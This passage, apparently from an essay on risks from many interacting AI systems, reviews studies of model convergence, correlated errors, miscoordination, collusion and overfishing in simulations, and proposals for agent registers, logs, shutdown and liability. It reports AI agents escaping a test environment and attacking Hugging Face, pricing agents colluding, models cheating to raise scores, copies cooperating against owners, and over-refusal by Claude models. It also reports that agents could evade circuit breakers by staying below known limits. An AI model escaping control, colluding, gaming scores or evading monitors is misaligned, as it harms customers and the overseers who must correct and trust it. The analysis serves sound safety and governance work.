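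These scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to one request share a topic and a format, so they can score as similar even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the main threshold used by Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Neither study measured how often people would do the same. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied, which suggests that some of the sameness is a default that users can override.

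Models also share mistakes, which is more worrying than sharing metaphors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined several collections of models, the largest containing 349, and found that two models often chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In a much smaller test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave 46 difficult science questions to GPT-4.1 and three Claude models. All four got six of them wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, each usually chose it consistently when asked again.

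Suppose five models each get 10% of questions wrong and a company acts on the majority's answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. If half of each model's errors come from questions that mislead all five, the majority is wrong 5.1% of the time. Adding more models of the same kind would barely help, because they would make the same shared mistakes.

Models can disagree about a Hong Kong activist but make the same mistake in physics, most likely because they acquire their political answers and their factual errors at different stages of training. They first learn facts, common misconceptions and stock phrases from huge, overlapping collections of text. Developers then train them further to shape their behaviour, concentrating on sensitive topics where customers or governments would object to a bad answer. Companies have little reason to change, for example,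 the metaphor their models usually use for time. This explanation fits the evidence, but companies keep too much of their training secret for outsiders to confirm it.

The studies also used different kinds of requests. Zhang and colleagues looked for ones that divided the models, while Jiang and colleagues used ones that people commonly make. A reader of only the first study would overestimate how much the models differ, and a reader of only the second would underestimate it.

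### Miscoordination: the same goal and incompatible plans

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, the agents want the same outcome but choose incompatible actions.

To demonstrate this, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move to the left. Another model described each road scene to the two copies. The models failed to clear a path in two of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 of 40 after it. Both sets of rules are meant to let the ambulance through, and either would have worked if both copies had followed it.

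A few words between the drivers would have solved the problem, so Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI gets better at communicating and predicting what others will do. It could persist where agents have no time to talk or can't share information. Even perfect agreement about values wouldn't prevent it, because either side of the road works as long as everyone chooses the same one.

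### Conflict: different goals and a result that is worse for everyone

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any case in which agents with partly different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. The term covers lawsuits and overfishing as well as war.

Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tons of fish, and the remaining fish double each month up to that limit. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the lake refills every month and they can fish forever. If each catches 12, only 40 tons remain after the first month. These grow to 80, the next catch reduces them to 20, and the fish run out in the third month. An agent that takes two extra tons keeps all of them but shares the loss of future fish with the other four.

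In an experiment called GovSim, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues gave 15 models problems like this one, involving fishing, grazing and pollution. Even the best model's agents kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Even agents with the same values and character will overfish if each wants the largest catch for itself, as happens when five companies deploy the same model to maximise their own profits.

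War games have produced similar results. In one described by Hammond and colleagues, AI agents controlled eight countries, and all five models tested showed some escalation even though peaceful options were available. A general advised by such a model can still reject the advice. But if both sides let AI respond to each other's moves at machine speed, people may have little time to intervene.

### Collusion: cooperation that people don't want

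Competing sellers are supposed to undercut each other, so customers can lose out when sellers cooperate. Two patient sellers can keep prices high without communicating if both understand that undercutting would lose them money over time. Suppose each earns 10 a month at a high price and 6 if they compete. A seller that undercuts the other earns 15 in the first month, but its rival then cuts its own price and both earn 6. The first seller gains 5 once and loses 4 in every later month, so it is worse off after two months of competition.

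In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms. They told each agent to seek long-term profit and never mentioned collusion. Over many rounds, prices settled above the competitive level, and minor changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above. Each agent was doing what its owner wanted, so better alignment with the owners would not have protected customers.

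Some evidence also comes from real markets. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Those algorithms were much simpler than language models.

### Many copies from one developer

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 showed that unwanted cooperation can happen outside a simulation. The hundreds of agents that took part all came from one developer, OpenAI, so rivalry between companies or countries had nothing to do with it.

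The incident is good evidence that many copies can act together without permission. It is weaker evidence that they shared a lasting goal, because agents with similar assignments may have similar reasons to help each other for a while. We also can't tell from it whether a mixture of agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have behaved better. Some of the escaped agents didn't join the attack, so a common origin doesn't guarantee identical behaviour.

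Copies may even be able to cooperate without communicating. Hammond and colleagues discuss reasoning in which an agent facing a near-copy of itself expects the copy to make the same choice. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both race, 4 and 0 if only one does), an agent that thinks its rival will make the same choice with probability q expects 3q from holding back and 4 − 2q from racing, so holding back is better if q is above 80%. Not all decision theorists accept this reasoning. If AI agents do use it, copies could avoid pointless fights, but they could also work together more easily against their owners.

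Having many AI systems therefore doesn't guarantee a variety of values. If ten companies use AI agents and seven of them build on the same model while the other three each use a different one, the variety index from the discussion of research methods gives 1/(0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), or about 1.9. Even that is too high if the four models share errors. The hope that several projects would check each other's power depends on their noticing different things and refusing different orders, which a count of companies doesn't measure.

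### What tests of today's models can't show

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and predictions about much more capable systems require assuming the trends will continue. Mazeika and colleagues found convergence among models whose abilities covered a limited range. If shared training text causes this convergence, systems that learn mainly from their own experience might diverge again. They might instead converge further if every developer rewards success at the same tasks.

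A more capable system may recognise a test and give whatever answer its developers want. Two systems with very different aims would then produce the same reassuring results, so similar scores would be weak evidence of similar values. Researchers can compare a system's answers with its behaviour, but they can't safely give it real power over people to find out whether it would still defer to them.

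Experimental games also limit what agents can do. A fishing agent in GovSim can't take over the lake or make a thousand copies of itself, and a pricing agent can't buy its competitor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went outside the environment built for them, which most laboratory games don't allow. Hammond and colleagues think greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse even as it reduces miscoordination, because a more capable agent with the wrong incentives is better at acting on them. This prediction is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on systems much more capable than people.

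## What developers and governments would need to prepare

If coordination leaves several AGI projects running, people will have to live with many AI systems whose values differ. Developers could prevent some disasters by aligning each system with its owner, but that wouldn't determine what happens when the systems interact.

### One or many people, one or many systems

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) divides the problem by how many stakeholders give instructions and how many AI systems carry them out. A stakeholder is a person, or an institution united enough to act like one.

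| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One stakeholder | A person with one assistant | A company with hundreds of agents |
| Many stakeholders | Several governments sharing a model | Rival companies and states, each with its own systems |

In 2020 most technical safety research dealt with one stakeholder and one system. Critch and Krueger don't expect this to last. Once somebody can safely hand work to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of control, its creators may disagree about how to use it, and rivals will buy or copy it. Merging projects wouldn't reduce the stakeholders to one either. MacAskill's consortium would be a single project, but its nine founding countries would still have to agree on what it should do.

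Systems that each work roughly as their owners intended can still do damage together. On 6 May 2010, trading programs belonging to competing firms helped push US share prices down by about 9%, much of it within minutes, before prices recovered. Critch and Krueger worry that AI could spread such "flash crashes" beyond the stock market. They also describe how two teams could create a dangerous system that neither has tested. One team's system lacks a crucial ability until it finds and uses an algorithm that the other team has published.

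Ordinary diplomacy might be enough. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. Critch and Krueger think it is wise to work out technical solutions before anyone needs them, though they don't predict that diplomacy will fail with AI. Their advice seems right because models improve so much in a single year.

### Specifications and mixed tests

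A published model specification helps other people predict how a model will treat them and their own agents. OpenAI first published one in 2024, and Anthropic published a long "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026. Both cover how models should deal with other AI systems. Under OpenAI's specification, text from a tool or website has no authority by default, so a rival's agent can't simply give the model orders. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest with the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests, and to refuse to help other AIs, including copies of itself, do anything unsafe.

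A specification describes only what the developer intends, and models often depart from it when values conflict. Developers therefore also need to test their models alongside other developers' models. This takes much more work than testing each model alone, because ten models can form 220 different groups of three and 2,002 groups of five, counting groups that include several copies of the same model.

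Such tests can uncover weaknesses that don't show up in a conversation with one person. In November 2025 Microsoft released a simulated market in which customers' agents bought from businesses' agents. The buying agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so a seller that responded quickly could beat one with a better offer.

Methods for evaluating AI are still poor. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers can't yet evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that each step from a model to a group of agents makes the results more variable. Most testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A company that tests only with its own models will learn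 little about how they behave with other companies' models.

### When rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) called it the first exercise of its kind. Each company had already released the models being tested, but gave the other access to versions with fewer safeguards.

The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes how each company found weaknesses in the other's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had weak safeguards against simulated requests for help with terrorist attacks and bioweapons. Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of false statements, which made them less useful. Anthropic also found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, a result that would have looked less credible coming from OpenAI. Both companies warned that the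 tests were artificial, and Anthropic said its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

The cooperation was fragile. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude shortly afterwards, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms by using Claude data for competitive purposes.

The two companies later discussed a legally binding successor that would have barred each from keeping the other's data, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* (September 2026). The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* adds that the talks took place earlier in the year and that the deal excluded unreleased models. Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026) described the negotiations as continuing.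 Two days later, Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) reported that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons after reaching the contract stage. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of other reporting, so this is weak evidence.

Ehsan suggests that such a deal is hard to sign because a tester learns where its rival's model fails and collects answers it could use for distillation. Also, if the tester gives a warning and the developer releases the model anyway, the warning can become evidence against the developer in court. A company that agrees to testing takes on these risks while its competitors avoid them, so Ehsan thinks the practice would need a rule that covers everyone.

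Even a signed deal would have had two gaps. First, it would have excluded unreleased models and so missed dangers that appear during development, as happened when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Second, each company examined the other's models separately in the 2025 exercise, but finding out how Claude and GPT agents behave together would require putting them in the same test.

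### Identifying agents and recording their actions

One of the 272 specialists surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, has the most detailed plan for keeping track of them.

Developers and governments would give every AI agent an unforgeable identity. The agent's owner registers a public key, a long number that anyone can look up, and the agent signs its messages with a matching secret key. Whoever receives a message can check the signature and find the legally responsible owner in the register. If an agent creates another agent, the same owner is legally responsible for both.

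The agent's actions would go into a log that is hard to alter. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. Outsiders need copies of the codes, or an owner could change an entry and recalculate the codes that follow. The log also can't show actions that the agent never recorded.

Parts of this system already exist. In October 2025, Visa published a protocol that lets online shops recognise approved shopping agents by their signatures. But there is no general register of agents, and the law doesn't require one. The EU's AI Act requires systems that deal directly with people to disclose that they are AI, but it doesn't require an agent to tell another agent who owns it.

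Identification works mainly where banks, shops and cloud companies refuse to deal with unidentified agents, because an agent that breaks into a computer won't identify itself. A register that traces every action to an owner could also help a government watch its critics. Pseudonyms that only a court could match to a person would reduce this danger but slow down investigations.

### Stopping an agent that exceeds its authority

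An owner can stop an ordinary agent by ending its program, and other companies can cut it off by cancelling its credentials. A developer can also withdraw access to a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Stopping one agent may not stop its work, because the agent may already have copied itself or passed the task to others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose tracking every task an agent delegates, so that an authorised overseer could stop them all. They would also require a procedure for restarting safely after a false alarm.

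Stopping all AI systems at once can be dangerous too. Critch and Krueger point out that a hospital can manage when one doctor is ill, but not when all of them stay at home. Stopping only some systems can be even worse. A pilot can normally take off safely, but not if the air traffic controllers have just gone on strike. Developers would have to plan which agents stop first and who takes over, and rehearse the plan with companies whose agents depend on theirs.

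Financial exchanges use a simpler tool, the automatic trading pause. During the flash crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar "circuit breakers" for agents, triggered by signs such as a sudden jump in transactions. They would keep some triggers secret, since capable agents might learn to stay just below a known limit.

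In 2026, planning for shutdown is still mostly left to each company. Developers who signed the Paris Call promised ways to shut down their own models, but not a joint procedure for stopping agents from several companies.

### Reporting incidents across borders

Models from different developers can share a flaw, so a report about one company's agent can warn the others. The report should name the models involved and their owners, describe what the agents did, and reach other developers before the same thing happens elsewhere.

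Two laws already require developers to report some incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models who follow the code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. An attack that only broke into a company's computers would count only if it fit another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards.

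Neither law requires the authority that receives a report to warn every other country at risk. The United States and China could warn each other through their new channel, if they use it. Altman supports a formal process for disclosing significant incidents to government, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*.

The rules for reporting nuclear accidents offer a model for reporting AI incidents. In April 1986 the Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to notify others of an accident that might affect them. A similar convention for AI would be harder to enforce, since a hidden AI incident may leave nothing for a neighbouring country to detect.

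Companies also have reasons not to report incidents. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control. If reporting mainly helps others sue them, developers will define incidents narrowly. Aviation regulators partly solve this problem by protecting people who promptly report their own mistakes while still punishing deliberate violations. An AI law could do the same without excusing companies from paying their victims.

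### Harm caused by several owners' agents

Courts can't make an AI agent pay damages, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains, so they have to find a responsible person or company. That gets harder when agents with different owners cause harm together.

Suppose AI agents belonging to three equally careless companies cause $9 million of damage, and one company goes bankrupt. If each company is liable only for its share, the victim gets $6 million. Under "joint and several" liability, the victim can collect the full $9 million from the other two. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes this rule for harm that courts can't divide between careless deployers and users of generative AI. Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception to share-only liability for some environmental damage. In the paper's experiments, mock jurors shifted some blame from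 the AI system to its user, who may be less able to pay.

The rule gives companies a reason to avoid careless partners. It can also be unfair, because a company that was 5% at fault may have to pay everyone else's share too. The paper acknowledges that the rule might slow down the use of AI.

Liability is hardest to assign when nobody was careless. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds no liability framework for harm that emerges from several agents when no single action was harmful. European rules that take effect on 9 December 2026 treat software as a product and allow joint and several liability, but companies cannot claim under them, and people who claim must show that a product was defective. *Mind The Gap* (2026) adds that the AI Act's division of companies into providers and deployers gives no clear way to attribute behaviour that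 emerges from several parts.

English law is unsettled too. Companies can agree in advance by contract how to share losses, but a stranger harmed by their agents isn't a party to that contract. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has left open how such contracts would interact with negligence law when several agents are involved.

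Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents somewhat like a company, which is liable as a single body. But a group of agents might exist for only an hour and, unlike a company, have no address or assets. The agents' owners would therefore need insurance or a deposit to compensate victims. Insurers could charge more for agents without good controls once they had enough incident reports to estimate the risk.

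### The least careful developer

Developers differ greatly in how well they control their models. The security company Gray Swan tested how often models cheated to get a higher score instead of doing the task. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. But a single test can't identify the least careful developer. Two of Google's larger models did very well on a different test, of resistance to malicious instructions.

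Making the most careful developers safer may reduce the total risk only slightly. Suppose nine developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a tenth has a 50% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 54%. Halving the risk from each of the nine careful developers lowers that total only to about 52%, while halving the risk from the tenth lowers it to about 31%.

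This is the main argument for minimum standards that everyone must meet. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they are modelling it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. But a careless AI developer could ignore a voluntary body, whereas brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which a government agency supervises.

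The AI Act is compulsory, but it has gaps when agents from several companies work together. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the act doesn't explain how to assess the risks of a system that chooses other companies' agents while it is running. Such a combination may be dangerous even if every part complies with the law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that many companies making the tools that agents use fall outside the act's main categories. The act requires human oversight only for high-risk uses, and lawmakers have postponed those requirements until at least December 2027.

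Some developers will remain outside any standard, so governments also have to prepare for dangerous systems they fail to prevent. They can require banks and hospitals to fix security flaws quickly, keep backups offline and practise working without their computers. The lag between the leading developers and those behind them gives defenders some time. If open-weight models match the hacking ability of the best closed models four to seven months later, a hospital that needs three months to repair the flaws found by a closed model can finish in time, but one that needs a year can't.

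Governments need their own experts to know when that time is running out. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models before release since 2024, but it needs developers' consent. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. *Regulating AI Agents* recommends that the EU's AI Office pool what it learns from different companies, because no single company can see how all the agents interact.

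### Markets with rules for agents

Tomašev and colleagues think the first AGI might be a "patchwork" of agents that each lack general intelligence. One agent might search for company accounts, a second extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a fourth divides up the work. With enough specialists, the group could do most intellectual tasks. No single developer would have built this AGI, so nobody would have tested it before release.

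One proposal is to have agents trade in a monitored market, connected to the open internet and real financial systems only through controlled channels. The market's operators could limit each agent to its registered role, such as analysing data. Before taking on a risky task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had behaved maliciously or negligently. Agents would also pay for costs they impose on others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with repetitive text would pay a higher fee, because the clutter makes searching harder for everyone.

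Operators would watch for groups of agents that suddenly solve much harder problems or accumulate a lot of computing power. They could then limit such a group's resources or slow its communications. Tomašev and colleagues think a market of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, since overseers can observe messages between agents more easily than reasoning inside a model.

The plan has serious weaknesses, several of which the paper acknowledges. The market is useful only if it affects the outside world, but every channel that lets it do so is a possible escape route. People may also be unable to check the agents' actions fast enough. If 10,000 agents each propose one important action an hour and a person needs two minutes to check it, more than 300 people would have to be checking at all times.

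Safety checks also cost money. If they raise the cost of a task from $1.00 to $1.10, customers will choose unchecked agents unless they value the safety certificate at more than ten cents. Whoever controls the register and the emergency stop would have enormous power, and a company, a government or the agents themselves might seize that control. Nobody has built such a market on a large scale, and it would protect people only from agents whose owners chose or were required to use it.

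### A bargain between parties with different aims

Rules can limit what agents do to each other, but the agents' owners may still want incompatible things. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why states fight when both sides would do better by settling. His answer also applies to companies, or to the AI systems that negotiate for them.

Suppose two parties, A and B, both want a resource worth 100. In a conflict, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 20 in damage. A can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 20 = 20. Any agreement that gives A between 40 and 80 and leaves the rest to B is at least as good for both as fighting. If they split the gain from peace equally, A gets 60 and B gets 40, so each is 20 better off than if they fought.

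Different aims can make agreement easier. Suppose the resource has two parts. A values them at 80 and 20, while B values them at 20 and 80. Each can take the part it prefers and get a value of 80.

Private information can prevent a deal. Suppose that, in the first version, B may secretly be strong, with an 80% chance of winning. A strong B expects 60 from fighting, so it will reject anything less. A can offer 60, which either type of B accepts, and keep 40. Or it can offer 20, which only a weak B accepts, and keep 80. If a strong B refuses, they fight and A expects 20 − 20 = 0. If A thinks there is a 75% chance that B is weak, the low offer is worth 60 to A on average, compared with 40 from the high offer, so A makes the low offer and accepts a 25% chance of conflict.

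B can't solve this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would make the same claim. It could let inspectors test its systems, but the inspectors might learn how to defeat those systems. A trusted evaluator who reported only the overall result would help, if one existed.

Even when both sides know everything, they can fail to reach a deal if they can't commit to keeping it. Suppose they agree that A gets 60 and B gets 40, but B has to dismantle its defences first. A could then take all 100 without a fight. If B thinks A will keep its promise with probability r, B expects 40r from the agreement and 20 from fighting, so B agrees only if r is above 50%. The parties could exchange smaller concessions in stages, or let a third party hold B's share until B has disarmed.

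AI systems might make their promises more believable by showing each other their code. This works only if the code they show is the code they are running, and if their owners can't replace it afterward. Owners also may not want systems that can make binding commitments on their behalf.

The parties may also disagree about facts. Critch and Krueger discuss work by Critch and Stuart Russell on plans that give more weight over time to whichever side predicts better. Both sides may sign willingly because each expects to predict better, but the side whose predictions fail will then have a reason to leave.

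### Whether preparation makes many systems more likely

Preparing for many AI systems could help bring them about. Common standards make it easier for newcomers to connect their agents to everyone else's. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn that easier connections could make the network of agents grow faster than its safeguards. Governments that feel prepared may also try less hard to limit the number of projects.

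If preparing for many systems makes that outcome more likely, whether it is still worthwhile depends on how well the preparation works. Suppose there is an 80% chance of ending up with many systems, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% with many and 10% with few. The total risk is 18%. If preparation makes many systems certain, it is still worthwhile if it reduces the risk with many systems to 15%, but it does more harm than good if it reduces that risk only to 19%.

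The main reply is that most of these measures would also help if there were only a few projects, or one. A single developer running thousands of agents would still need logs, a way to stop the agents and outsiders able to test them. Incident reports and offline backups are useful however many projects there are.

The objection is stronger against open markets for agents, which make it easier to use many systems together. Governments could reasonably start with reporting, liability and public testing, and require identification and emergency stops that work before they let agents from different owners trade freely.
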